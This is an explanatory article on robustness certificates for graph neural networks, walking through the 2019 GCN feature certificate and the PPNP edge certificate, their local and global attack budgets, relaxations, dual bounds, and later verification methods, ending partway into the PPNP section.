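# Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks to Edge and Feature Attacks: The Certificates for GCN and PPNP and Their Local and Global Budgets

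## What a robustness certificate for a graph neural network says

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the items in a network from their properties and the links between them. Typical uses are sorting scientific papers into research fields by their words and citations, and spotting fraudulent accounts by their activity and contacts. A robustness certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change in a stated set, such as every way of adding or removing up to five links. The first two certificates for GNNs came from the Technical University of Munich in 2019. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) covers changes to the items' properties, and *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) covers changes to the links.

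Before certificates existed, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Nettack alters a few edges and node features so that the model misclassifies one chosen node. On a citation network, it cut the share of target nodes that a standard model classified correctly from 90% to 1%, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested seven popular heuristic defences with custom attacks. All seven were less robust than originally reported, and some did worse than an undefended model. A certificate guarantees that no attack within its stated set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

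### One graph, two matrices, two models

In node classification, a few nodes of a single large graph carry known class labels, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge runs from node $i$ to node $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each node and a column for each of $D$ features. In a citation graph, a feature usually stands for a word, and the entry is 1 if the word occurs in the paper's abstract. An attack flips entries of $A$ if it targets edges and entries of $X$ if it targets features.

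For each node, the model computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities without changing their order, so certificates work with the scores directly. Unlike in image classification, a node's scores also depend on other nodes, so an attacker can change its predicted class without modifying the node itself.

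The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, mixes information between neighbours in every layer. With two layers its formula is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The computation runs from the inside outwards. The trained weights $W_0$ turn each node's features into a shorter vector. Multiplication by $\hat A$ then replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and those of its neighbours, where neighbour $u$ of node $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$. Here $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$, itself included, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of these numbers. ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A second set of trained weights and another multiplication by $\hat A$ produce the class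 scores, so a node's prediction depends only on nodes up to two steps away. The weights in $\hat A$ are larger for neighbours that have few neighbours of their own. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, suggests that this may be why Nettack tends to link its targets to such nodes.

PPNP, short for personalized propagation of neural predictions, does the two jobs one after the other. In the design of Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, a small neural network $f_\theta$ first scores each node from its own features alone. The model then averages these scores over the graph, with weights from personalized PageRank. To picture the weights, imagine a walker who starts at node $v$. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, or jumps back to $v$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The weight of node $u$ for node $v$ is the share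 of time that the walker spends at $u$ in the long run. The variant that Bojchevski and Günnemann certify, π-PPNP, has the formula

$$Y=\mathrm{softmax}(\Pi H),\qquad H_{v,:}=f_\theta(X_{v,:}),\qquad \Pi=(1-\alpha)\,(I-\alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of outgoing edge counts. Row $v$ of $\Pi$ is the personalized PageRank vector of $v$, and its entries sum to one. The original PPNP has the symmetric matrix $\hat A$ in place of $D^{-1}A$, and Klicpera and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the probability of jumping back, so the two papers give the letter opposite meanings. Bojchevski and Günnemann report that the variant predicts about as well as the original. The original, for its part, is no toy: it classified 85.3% of test nodes correctly on the citation graph Cora-ML, against 83.4% for a GCN.

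In PPNP, $A$ occurs only in $\Pi$, outside the neural network. Once the scores $H$ are fixed, a node's final score is a linear function of its PageRank vector, however complicated $f_\theta$ is. In a GCN, $X$ is inside the ReLU and $A$ appears in both layers. This difference largely explains why the first edge certificate was for PPNP, while the GCN certificate of the same year did not cover edge attacks.

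### The worst-case margin

The margin of a node is the score of its class minus the score of a rival class. While the margin is positive against every rival, the prediction stands. A certificate therefore asks how small the margin can become. Let $t$ be the node in question, $y$ its class, $c$ a rival class and $f_{t,c}(G)$ the score that the model computes for class $c$ at node $t$ on graph $G$. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the set of admissible perturbations, that is, all versions of the graph that the attacker is able to produce, the unchanged one included. The worst-case margin is

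$$m^*_t(y,c)=\min_{\tilde G\in\mathcal Q}\big[f_{t,y}(\tilde G)-f_{t,c}(\tilde G)\big].$$

If this number is positive for every rival class $c$, the prediction for $t$ is robust. With seven classes, this means solving six minimisation problems per node. Both 2019 papers start from this minimum. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does too, although its models and methods are otherwise quite different.

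A three-node graph illustrates the minimum for π-PPNP with $\alpha=0.85$. Nodes $t$ and $u$ link to each other, node $w$ links to $t$, and the attacker can only add an edge from $t$ to $w$. Suppose the neural network's scores, computed from features alone, are 2 points higher for class $y$ than for class $c$ at $t$, but 1 point lower at $u$ and 5 points lower at $w$. On the clean graph, the walker from $t$ spends 54% of the time at $t$ and 46% at $u$, so the margin is $0.54\cdot 2-0.46\cdot 1=0.62$. With the extra edge, the walker divides the 46% equally between $u$ and $w$, and the margin drops to $-0.30$. The worst-case margin is the smaller of the two values, so $t$ is not robust. If the score for $y$ at $w$ were only 3 points lower than the score for $c$, the margin after the attack would be 0.16, and $t$ would be robust against this attacker.

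Checking every possible perturbed graph is infeasible at realistic sizes. Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes and so about nine million ordered pairs of nodes. An attacker who may flip any two of those pairs can choose among some 40 trillion graphs. Most methods instead solve an easier problem, a relaxation, in which the attacker may also make impossible changes, such as adding half an edge. Because the relaxed set contains every admissible perturbation, the minimum margin over it is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

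If the lower bound is above zero, the worst-case margin is too, which proves that the prediction is robust. A negative lower bound does not settle whether the prediction is robust, because the relaxed minimum may belong to a graph with fractional edges that no attacker could build. If the bound is $-0.1$, for example, the true worst-case margin could be $0.3$ or $-0.05$.

One admissible graph that changes a node's prediction proves that the node is not robust. Running the original, unrelaxed model on any admissible graph gives a margin, and the worst-case margin cannot be higher than this value. If the margin is negative for some rival class, the graph is an adversarial example. If it is positive for every rival class, this attack has failed, but a better one might still succeed. Both 2019 papers take their candidate graphs from the solution of the relaxed problem, which indicates the most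 damaging changes. A node can therefore be provably robust, provably non-robust or undecided, and the share of undecided nodes measures how loose the method is.

A certificate is sound if it never certifies a node whose prediction some admissible change would alter. It is exact if, in addition, every node it fails to certify is non-robust. A method that certified no nodes would be sound, so the usefulness of a sound method depends on how close its bound comes to the true worst case and how much computation it needs. Of the two 2019 certificates, the one for PPNP is exact when the attacker faces only per-node limits. When the total number of changes is also limited, it gives a lower bound, as the GCN certificate always does.

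### What the attacker may change: local and global budgets

A certificate means little without its set $\mathcal Q$. An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph would defeat any useful model, so the papers limit the number of changes. For features, Zügner and Günnemann use two limits at once:

$$\|\tilde X-X\|_0\le Q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\tilde X_{n,:}-X_{n,:}\|_0\le q\ \text{ for every node } n,$$

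where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. The global budget $Q$ limits the changes in total, and the local budget $q$ limits the changes at any one node. Since a GCN has a short reach, only the nodes within that reach of the target matter for the count.

For edge attacks, Bojchevski and Günnemann also divide the possible edges into groups, including fixed edges, which the attacker cannot change, and fragile edges, which the attacker can switch on or off whether or not the clean graph contains them. The attacker can only delete edges if the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones, and can only add edges if they are exactly the absent ones. The global budget $B$ limits the total number of switched edges, and the local budget $b_v$ limits the number of switched edges that start at node $v$. Edges are directed in this scheme. In an undirected graph, each edge occupies two entries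 of $A$, so Hojny and colleagues let $2Q$ entries change for a budget of $Q$ edges.

An example with four nodes, each with three fragile edges, shows how local and global budgets differ. With no budget, the attacker can produce $2^{12}=4{,}096$ graphs from these twelve edges.

| Budget | Count | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Local budget of 1 | $(1+3)^4$ | 256 |
| Global budget of 2 | $1+12+66$ | 79 |
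| Both | $1+12+54$ | 67 |

Under a local budget of 1, the attacker has four options at each node, which are to leave its edges alone or to switch one of the three, so the four nodes together allow $4^4=256$ combinations. Under a global budget of 2, the attacker can make no change, one of 12 single changes, or one of the $\binom{12}{2}=66$ pairs of changes. When both budgets apply, the local budget rules out the 12 pairs with both changes at the same node, three for each of the four nodes, leaving 54 pairs.

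Both budgets restrict the attacker in this example. The local budget of 1 alone would allow four changes, one at each of four nodes, while the global budget of 2 alone would allow two changes at the same node. Raising the local budget to 2 would make it redundant, because the global budget already limits the total to two changes. Raising the global budget to 4 instead would make the global budget redundant, because the local budget already limits the total to four.

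With only local budgets, the changes at each node can be chosen independently. This is why 256 is a product, and an algorithm can exploit this independence. A global budget links the choices, because a change at one node leaves fewer changes available for the others. For PPNP, this makes finding the worst case NP-hard, even though the global budget leaves fewer possibilities to search.

Both kinds of budget count all changes as equally difficult. Günnemann points out that difficulty varies in practice, and that altering a node's attributes may be much easier than injecting edges. A certificate for "up to five edges" sets an exact limit but does not establish whether that limit is realistic for any actual attacker.

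### Three meanings of "global"

The literature uses the word "global" for several different things. A global budget, as above, limits the total number of changes. A global attack is an attempt to change the predictions of many nodes at once, whereas a local attack targets one node. A global guarantee bounds how many of a graph's predictions can change at once.

An attack and its budget can each be local or global, in any combination. Nettack is a local attack under a global budget because it targets one node with a limited total number of changes. The 2019 certificates can also account for a global budget, though each certificate concerns a single node. Hojny and colleagues use the same word for attacks in their introduction and for budgets a few pages later.

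Even under a global budget, each certificate covers only one node's prediction. Suppose that two nodes both fail certification under the same global budget. The attacker can change the first prediction only by inserting a certain edge, and the second only by making other changes that work only if that edge is absent. No single perturbed graph then changes both predictions. The number of certified nodes is still a valid guarantee for the whole graph, but it is pessimistic because it lets the attacker use a different graph for each node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) introduced collective certificates, which improve on this guarantee by restricting the attacker to one shared graph.

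### Before or after training, and how to count the results

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training and so changes the learned weights. In the formulas above, $W_0$, $W_1$ and $\theta$ stay fixed under evasion but depend on $\tilde G$ under poisoning. The worst-case margin under poisoning is therefore a minimum over perturbed graphs $\tilde G$, with the model retrained on each.

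The 2019 certificates assume fixed weights, so they cover only evasion. This matters because in node classification the unlabelled nodes usually belong to the graph on which the model trains. Zügner and colleagues therefore considered poisoning the more realistic threat, and their figure of 0.01 comes from models retrained on the attacked graph. The prediction for a certified node may still change if someone retrains the model after the attack. Certificates against poisoning came much later, with *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, which covers changes to node features.

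Papers also differ in which nodes they count. The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose prediction is certified, whether or not it is correct. Certified accuracy is the share whose prediction is both certified and correct. If 60 of 100 nodes have certified predictions and 55 of those predictions are correct, the certified ratio is 0.60 and the certified accuracy is 0.55. The difference can be much larger. A model that assigns every node to the same class has a certified ratio of 1 under any budget, however few of its predictions are correct, so papers need to report ordinary accuracy alongside the certified ratio.

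Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any single admissible attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann note that the true worst-case accuracy may well be higher, because the most harmful graph can differ from node to node.

### The benchmark graphs

Nearly all the experiments use the same citation graphs, in which nodes are papers, edges are citations, features record the words of a paper and classes are its topics. Both 2019 papers give these sizes:

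| Graph | Classes | Features | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7 | 2,879 | 2,995 | 8,416 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 3,703 | 3,312 | 4,715 |
| PubMed | 3 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,324 |

The graphs are sparse, averaging one to three edges per node, so a few changes can replace most of a node's neighbourhood. They are also small compared with commercial social networks, so good running times on them are weak evidence of speed on graphs with millions of nodes.

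Other papers use the same names for slightly different data. Klicpera and colleagues keep only the largest connected component of each graph, which leaves 2,810 nodes in Cora-ML and 2,110 in Citeseer. Kipf and Welling's "Cora", with 2,708 nodes and 1,433 features, is a different graph from Cora-ML. The training data also vary, even on identical graphs. Zügner and Günnemann give the model labels for 10% of the nodes, while Bojchevski and Günnemann select 20 nodes per class for training and validation. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

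## Feature changes on a GCN: the 2019 certificate of Zügner and Günnemann

Zügner and Günnemann certify a node against an attacker who can change node features but not edges. Features are binary, so each change flips an entry between 0 and 1. In a citation graph, a flip adds a word to a paper's abstract or deletes one. The attacker may flip entries at the target node and at any node close enough to influence it, up to $q$ per node and $Q$ in total.

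Certificates for image classifiers usually let every input value change by a small amount, often less than 0.1. On binary features, such a limit would forbid every change, since the smallest possible change is 1. Limiting the number of flipped features avoids this problem but makes the search discrete. The ReLUs also make the margin a non-convex function of the features, so a step-by-step search can get stuck at a point that is not the worst case. The method replaces both the discrete features and the ReLUs with linear constraints, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

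### Cutting the network down to one neighbourhood

With one hidden layer, the scores of a target $t$ depend only on the features of nodes up to two steps away and on the hidden values of $t$ and its direct neighbours. Zügner and Günnemann first remove everything else from the matrices. The feature matrix of Cora-ML has about 8.6 million entries. If 40 nodes lie within two steps of the target, about 115,000 remain.

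The sliced network gives $t$ the same scores as the full one, so slicing loses no precision. It also removes flips that could not affect $t$. A deeper GCN benefits less, because each additional layer extends the neighbourhood by one hop.

### How far each hidden unit can move

The next step is to find the range of values that each hidden unit can take under attack, before the ReLU. On the clean graph, hidden unit $j$ at node $m$ has the value

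$$\hat H_{mj}=\sum_n \hat A_{mn}\sum_d X_{nd}W_{dj}+b_j,$$

where $W$ holds the first layer's weights and $b_j$ is a constant that the model learns in training. Flipping feature $d$ at node $n$ changes this value by $\hat A_{mn}W_{dj}$ if the feature was 0, and by $-\hat A_{mn}W_{dj}$ if it was 1. The effects of several flips simply add up. To find the upper bound $S_{mj}$, the method takes the $q$ most helpful flips at each neighbour, pools them, keeps the $Q$ largest and adds their effects to the clean value. The lower bound $R_{mj}$ comes from the same procedure in the opposite direction.

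In a small example, two nodes $m$ and $n$ are each other's only neighbours, so every weight in $\hat A$ is 0.5. The hidden unit has weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 for three words and no constant. Node $m$ contains only the first word and node $n$ only the second, so the clean value at $m$ is $0.5\cdot 0.8-0.5\cdot 0.6=0.1$.

Adding the first word to $n$ raises this value by 0.4, deleting the second word from $n$ raises it by 0.3, and adding the third word to either node raises it by 0.2. With $q=1$ and $Q=2$, the attacker's best choice is to add the first word to $n$ and the third to $m$, which gives an upper bound of 0.7. Only flips at $m$ can lower the value, and the most effective one, deleting the first word, gives a lower bound of −0.3.

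Zügner and Günnemann prove that these bounds are the tightest possible, since some admissible perturbation reaches each of them. However, different units may need different perturbations, so a single attack may not be able to reach all the bounds at once. The bounds are quick to compute, and the time for all nodes together grows with $h(ND+Eq)$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units per node and $E$ the number of edges.

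In deeper layers the inputs are no longer binary, so the method uses interval arithmetic. To compute an upper bound, it multiplies positive weights by the previous layer's upper bounds and negative weights by its lower bounds, then sums the results. These bounds are looser, and Zügner and Günnemann leave better ones for deep networks to future work. Their experiments use a single hidden layer, so they do not measure how quickly the bounds loosen with depth.

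### The triangle relaxation

A unit's ReLU passes the value on unchanged if both bounds are positive and outputs zero if both are negative. In either case the unit behaves linearly, and the method represents it exactly. The difficulty comes from units whose range includes zero, like the one above, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.7.

An exact method would have to consider both cases for every such unit. A target with five neighbours and 32 hidden units per node has 192 ReLUs, which could mean up to $2^{192}$ combinations. As Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, point out, exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Zügner and Günnemann instead adopt a relaxation from earlier work on image classifiers. The output $H$ of a unit with input $\hat H$ becomes a variable that only has to satisfy

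$$H\ge 0,\qquad H\ge\hat H,\qquad H\le\frac{S\,(\hat H-R)}{S-R}.$$

On a plot of output against input, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at $(R,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(S,S)$. The real ReLU runs along its two lower edges. For the unit with $R=-0.3$ and $S=0.7$, the upper edge is the line $0.7\,(\hat H+0.3)$. At an input of 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxed output can be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. At the clean input of 0.1, it can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.28. Narrower bounds $R$ and $S$ make the triangle smaller, which keeps the relaxed output closer to the real one.

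### From binary features to a linear program

The features are still discrete. The method therefore lets every entry take any value between 0 and 1, and replaces the count of flips by the total amount of change:

$$\sum_{n,d}|\tilde X_{nd}-X_{nd}|\le Q,\qquad \sum_d|\tilde X_{nd}-X_{nd}|\le q\ \text{ for every node } n.$$

Every constraint is now linear, and the margin is a linear function of the final scores. Finding the smallest margin is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. Its minimum is a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

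Fractional features would let an attacker add half a word to each of many abstracts, but this gives no advantage when a fixed straight line replaces each ReLU. The bound on the margin is then a linear function of the features, so each flip lowers it by a fixed amount, and half a flip lowers it by half as much and uses half a unit of budget. An attacker with two half-flips at the same node does at least as well by completing the more damaging one and dropping the other, and a similar exchange works between nodes. Some optimal attack therefore consists only of whole flips.

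Contrary to what Zügner and Günnemann conclude, the linear program as a whole does not always have a binary optimum, because it optimizes the lines and the features together. Relaxing the features can therefore loosen the bound. One example is a node with no neighbours and a single feature $x$. Its two hidden units have inputs $x-0.5$ and $0.5-x$, and its margin is the sum of their outputs. Whether $x$ is 0 or 1, one unit outputs 0.5 and the other 0, so the margin is 0.5. At $x=0.5$ both outputs can be 0, so the linear program reaches a margin of 0.

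Certificates remain valid despite this gap, because allowing fractional features can only lower the bound. In practice, the bound seems to be only slightly lower. When Zügner and Günnemann optimised it fully, it equalled, for most nodes, the margin that the real network produced on an actual binary perturbation, so neither relaxation loosened the bound for those nodes.

### The dual as a backward pass

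A linear-programming solver could find the minimum, but the program has a variable for every feature entry and every hidden value in the neighbourhood, and each pair of target node and rival class needs its own program. Stopping the solver early does not give a certificate, because the value it has reached may still be above the minimum.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, which approaches the same optimum from below. Any permitted choice of the dual's variables, even a rough guess, gives a lower bound on that optimum. If the bound is positive for every rival class, the node is robust and no further optimisation is necessary.

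Zügner and Günnemann show that this dual has the form of a backward pass through the GCN, much like the one used to train a neural network. The pass starts at the output with −1 for the class $y$ and +1 for the rival $c$, then moves towards the features, multiplying by the transposed weights and propagation matrices. The value at each hidden unit, written $\hat\Phi$, is the rate at which the margin falls as the unit's output rises.

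A unit that is always on or always off behaves linearly, so it passes back $\hat\Phi$ unchanged if it is on and zero if it is off. If a unit's range includes zero, what it passes back depends on the sign of $\hat\Phi$.

If $\hat\Phi$ is positive, a high output lowers the margin, so the attacker's best option is the upper edge of the triangle. The pass multiplies $\hat\Phi$ by the slope of that edge, $S/(S-R)$, and lowers the bound by $\hat\Phi$ times the height of the edge at zero, $-SR/(S-R)$. If $\hat\Phi$ is negative, a low output lowers the margin. Any line through the origin with a slope $\Omega$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so each such slope gives a valid bound, and only the choice of slopes remains to be optimised.

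The unit with the range from −0.3 to 0.7 illustrates both signs. Suppose first that the margin falls by 1 when the unit's output rises by 1. At the clean input, the upper edge allows an output of 0.28, although the true output is 0.1. At the worst input, 0.7, the edge and the ReLU agree, so the bound on this unit's contribution is exact. If the margin instead rises by 1 with the output, the worst case is the minimum output, which is truly 0. A slope of $\Omega=0$ gives this value, while $\Omega=0.7$ gives the looser bound $0.7\cdot(-0.3)=-0.21$.

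Gradient ascent can search for the best slopes, because each slope only has to stay between 0 and 1. The default slope, $\Omega=S/(S-R)$, needs no search and makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. For this unit the default is 0.7, the worse of the two slopes just tried, but it is faster to use. Computing the bounds against all rival classes then takes roughly as long as running the sliced network once per class.

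### Spending the two budgets

When the backward pass arrives at the features, it yields a number $\hat\Phi_{nd}$ for each feature $d$ at each node $n$. A positive number means that raising the feature from 0 to 1 lowers the bound, while a negative one means that lowering it from 1 to 0 does. The potential damage of a flip is therefore

$$\Delta_{nd}=\begin{cases}\max(\hat\Phi_{nd},0)&\text{if }X_{nd}=0,\\ \max(-\hat\Phi_{nd},0)&\text{if }X_{nd}=1.\end{cases}$$

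Flips that would help the margin have damage 0, and a sensible attacker leaves them alone. If $\beta$ stands for the bound before any damage, the dual's value is

$$g=\beta-\sum_{n,d}\max\{\Delta_{nd}-(\eta_n+\rho),\,0\}-q\sum_n\eta_n-Q\rho.$$

The variable $\rho\ge 0$ belongs to the global budget, and each node $n$ has a variable $\eta_n\ge 0$ for its local budget. A flip at node $n$ incurs a penalty of $\rho+\eta_n$.

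For given slopes, Zügner and Günnemann derive the best dual variables $\rho$ and $\eta_n$ in closed form. They keep the $q$ largest damages at each node $n$, call the smallest of these $o_n$, and pool the damages kept at all nodes. The best $\rho$ is the $Q$-th largest value in the pool, and the best $\eta_n$ is $\max\{0,o_n-\rho\}$. With these values, the total deduction from $\beta$ equals the sum of the $Q$ largest damages in the pool.

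Suppose three nodes have four features each, $Q=2$, and the bound before damage is 1.5. The table below lists the potential damages. Its last two columns show the values that remain after applying the local budget.

| Node | Damages | Kept if $q=1$ | Kept if $q=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

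With $q=1$, the attacker takes the two largest values in the pool, 0.9 and 0.5, and gains 1.4. The bound falls to 0.1, which is still positive, so the prediction is safe against this rival class. With $q=2$, the attacker can make both flips at node 1 and gain $0.9+0.7=1.6$. The bound falls to −0.1, so the method cannot certify the node.

The dual formula gives the same total for $q=1$. The second-largest value in the pool is 0.5, so $\rho=0.5$. At node 1, $\eta_1=0.9-0.5=0.4$, and at the other two nodes $\eta$ is 0. The threshold $\eta_n+\rho$ is then 0.9 for a flip at node 1 and 0.5 for a flip elsewhere. No flip does more damage than its threshold, so the sum over $n$ and $d$ in the formula is zero. The deduction is $q\sum_n\eta_n+Q\rho=0.4+1.0=1.4$.

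For simplicity, the example keeps the damages and the starting value of 1.5 fixed as $q$ changes. In the full method, both depend on the budgets, because a larger budget widens the range of the hidden units. In the two-node example above, raising $q$ from 1 to 2 widens the range from $[-0.3,0.7]$ to $[-0.6,0.8]$ and increases the triangle's height at zero from 0.21 to 0.34.

As long as the slopes stay fixed, the damage from one flip does not depend on which other flips the attacker makes, so handling a global budget requires only a sort. For edge changes on PPNP, a global budget makes the problem NP-hard. The ReLUs are what make the GCN problem difficult. Without them, the scores would be linear in the features, the damages would be exact, and the same sort would find the true worst-case margin.

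The sort also produces an attack. In the example with $q=2$, the method would flip the two most damaging features at node 1 and run the original network on the changed features to test whether the node is provably non-robust.

### Results on normally trained GCNs

Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units on the three citation graphs, trained in the ordinary way on 10% of the labels. They set the local budget to 1% of the feature dimensions, which is about 29 flips per node on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. The results below are averages over five random data splits, and the certified share is the certified ratio at $Q=12$.

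| Graph | Certified share at $Q=12$ | Average largest certified $Q$ | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 16.36 | 83% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 6.77 | 67% |
| PubMed | 15% | 5.82 | 86% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness in these figures, since PubMed has the most accurate model but the smallest certified share. The local budget restricts the attacker only on PubMed, where the 12 flips available in total must be spread over at least three nodes. On Cora-ML and Citeseer, the limits of 29 and 37 flips per node have no effect because they exceed that total.

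Most of the uncertified nodes are in fact vulnerable, so the low certified share is not mainly the result of a loose bound. At $Q=12$, the method found working attacks for about two thirds of the nodes on Citeseer and a quarter on Cora-ML. Roughly a sixth of the nodes on Citeseer and a fifth on Cora-ML were undecided, meaning that the method neither certified them nor found an attack. Across all three graphs and all values of $Q$, the undecided share never exceeded 30%.

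The default slopes account for part of the looseness. Compared with optimised slopes, they lowered the average largest certified $Q$ by 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann call the difference negligible and use the default in all their later experiments, including those in the table. On PubMed, however, 2.3 is large compared with an average of 5.82.

Robust nodes tend to be surrounded by nodes of their own predicted class. Zügner and Günnemann define neighbourhood purity as the share of nodes within two steps that the model assigns to the same class as the target. On Cora-ML, almost all nodes certified against 50 or more flips have a purity of at least 80%. A plausible reason is that their neighbourhoods contain little evidence for another class that an attacker could build on.

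Nodes with a medium number of neighbours were the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a node with many neighbours gives an attacker more places to make changes, while a node with few is influenced more by each one. They did not test this explanation separately. Labelled nodes were also more robust on average than unlabelled ones, as expected, since the model trained on their labels.

These figures are for models that were not trained to resist attacks. Every step of the bound is differentiable, so training can also raise it. By training models this way, Zügner and Günnemann considerably increased the share of certified nodes.

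### Which models and features the method covers

The proof applies to any network whose layers multiply by a fixed propagation matrix, then apply trained weights and a ReLU. The matrix can differ from layer to layer and need not be the $\hat A$ of a standard GCN. PPNP with a ReLU network fits this form if the early layers use the identity matrix and the last layer uses the PageRank matrix $\Pi$. Slicing helps much less for PPNP, since a PageRank vector can give weight to every node that a random walk can reach.

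The certificate requires a propagation matrix that does not depend on the features. A graph attention network computes each neighbour's weight from the features of both nodes. A feature flip then changes both the propagation weights and the values they multiply, so the constraints are no longer linear. Edge changes also make the constraints nonlinear, because they turn the entries of $\hat A$ into variables.

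The method also relies on binary features. The bounds on the first hidden layer and the formula for damage both assume that an entry can change in only one direction and by exactly 1. A user's age or the amount of a transaction has no single "flipped" value, so a certificate for such data would need a different definition of an admissible change, for example a range for each feature.

### Later certificates by abstract interpretation

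Later methods for feature attacks run forwards through the network. They use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces all the values a quantity might take with one simple set containing them. They pass this set through each layer, then check that the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in the final set.

Liu, Peng and colleagues use intervals as their sets in the 2020 conference paper *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Intervals on binary features would be useless, because a range from 0 to 1 for every feature contains every possible input, so they start at the output of the first layer. The upper limit for each hidden unit is its clean value plus the $q$ largest possible increases, and the lower limit is its clean value minus the $q$ largest possible decreases. A faster variant multiplies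 the single largest change by $q$. The limits then pass through the remaining layers by interval arithmetic, for all nodes at once and without slicing.

The comparison with the 2019 method sets the local and global limits to the same number, so in effect only the total number of changes is limited. The GCNs are also smaller, with 8 units in the first hidden layer, so the figures do not match those in the previous table. The times reported are for certifying all nodes of a graph.

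| Graph | 2019 method: average largest budget | 2019 method: time | Intervals: average largest budget | Intervals: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.82 | 24.38 s | 7.26 | under 1 s |
| Citeseer | 6.75 | 16.53 s | 3.79 | 1 s |
| PubMed | 9.65 | 89.73 s | 5.78 | 6 s |

Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of 24, 16 and 15 times, but the average budget that the method can certify falls by 40% to 57%. The two methods certify almost the same number of nodes at small budgets, and the gap widens as the budget grows. The faster method is hard to justify for a single check on graphs of this size, since the slower one takes at most a minute and a half. It makes more sense for checks that are repeated many times or run on a much larger graph.

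Interval bounds are loose because they treat each hidden unit independently. Suppose that two hidden units always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and that the margin is 0.5 plus the first value minus the second. The true margin is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second and gets a lower bound of −0.5. The 2019 method gives tighter bounds because it requires all hidden units to depend on the same perturbed features.

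Polyhedra keep some of these connections by bounding each hidden value above and below with linear expressions instead of two fixed numbers. If both units in the example equal $x$, their difference is $x-x=0$ and the bound is exact. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to GCNs in *Certifying robustness of graph convolutional networks for node perturbation*. In their experiments, the approach made the bounds tighter and certification faster. Using it during training can also make a GCN more robust.

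Other work has relaxed the restriction to ReLUs. *Graph Convolutional Network Robustness Verification Algorithm* (2024) uses linear programming, handles S-shaped activation functions and reports more precise verification than earlier methods. Ladner and colleagues allow any activation function that acts on each value separately. They represent the possible values by polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials in shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. For example, a polynomial zonotope can represent the curve of points $(\alpha,\alpha^2)$ exactly, while a box or a triangle can only enclose it.

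A graph convolution with fixed edges is linear, so their method computes it exactly. It approximates only the activation functions, by fitting a polynomial and adding a margin for the polynomial's error. The running time is polynomial in the number of uncertain features. The input sets are continuous, which suits measured quantities better than a limited number of word flips. The same representation can include uncertain edges, but the propagation weights then vary along with the features they multiply.

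## Edge changes on PPNP with a limit per node: the exact certificate of Bojchevski and Günnemann

The feature certificate for the GCN requires a fixed propagation matrix, but an edge attack changes that matrix. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this problem by certifying π-PPNP. When the only limits on the attack are per node, their method determines for every node whether it is robust.

### The margin as an average along a walk

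An edge attack leaves the neural network's scores $H$ unchanged. For a predicted class $y$ and a rival class $c$, let $\delta_v=H_{v,y}-H_{v,c}$ be the score difference at node $v$. The margin of the target $t$ is then

$$m_t=\sum_v \Pi_{tv}\,\delta_v .$$

The attacker can change how much time the PageRank walker from $t$ spends at each node, but cannot change any $\delta_v$. The worst case is the admissible graph on which this distribution of time is most damaging.

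The margin is linear in the PageRank vector, which is itself a nonlinear function of the edges. Adding an edge at a node lowers the probability that the walk follows each of that node's other edges, and this affects every later step of the walk. In the formula for $\Pi$, the adjacency matrix is inside an inverse. Because the margin is linear in the PageRank vector, it can still be written as a sum of fixed rewards, one for each visit to a node, and mathematicians have long known how to optimise such sums.

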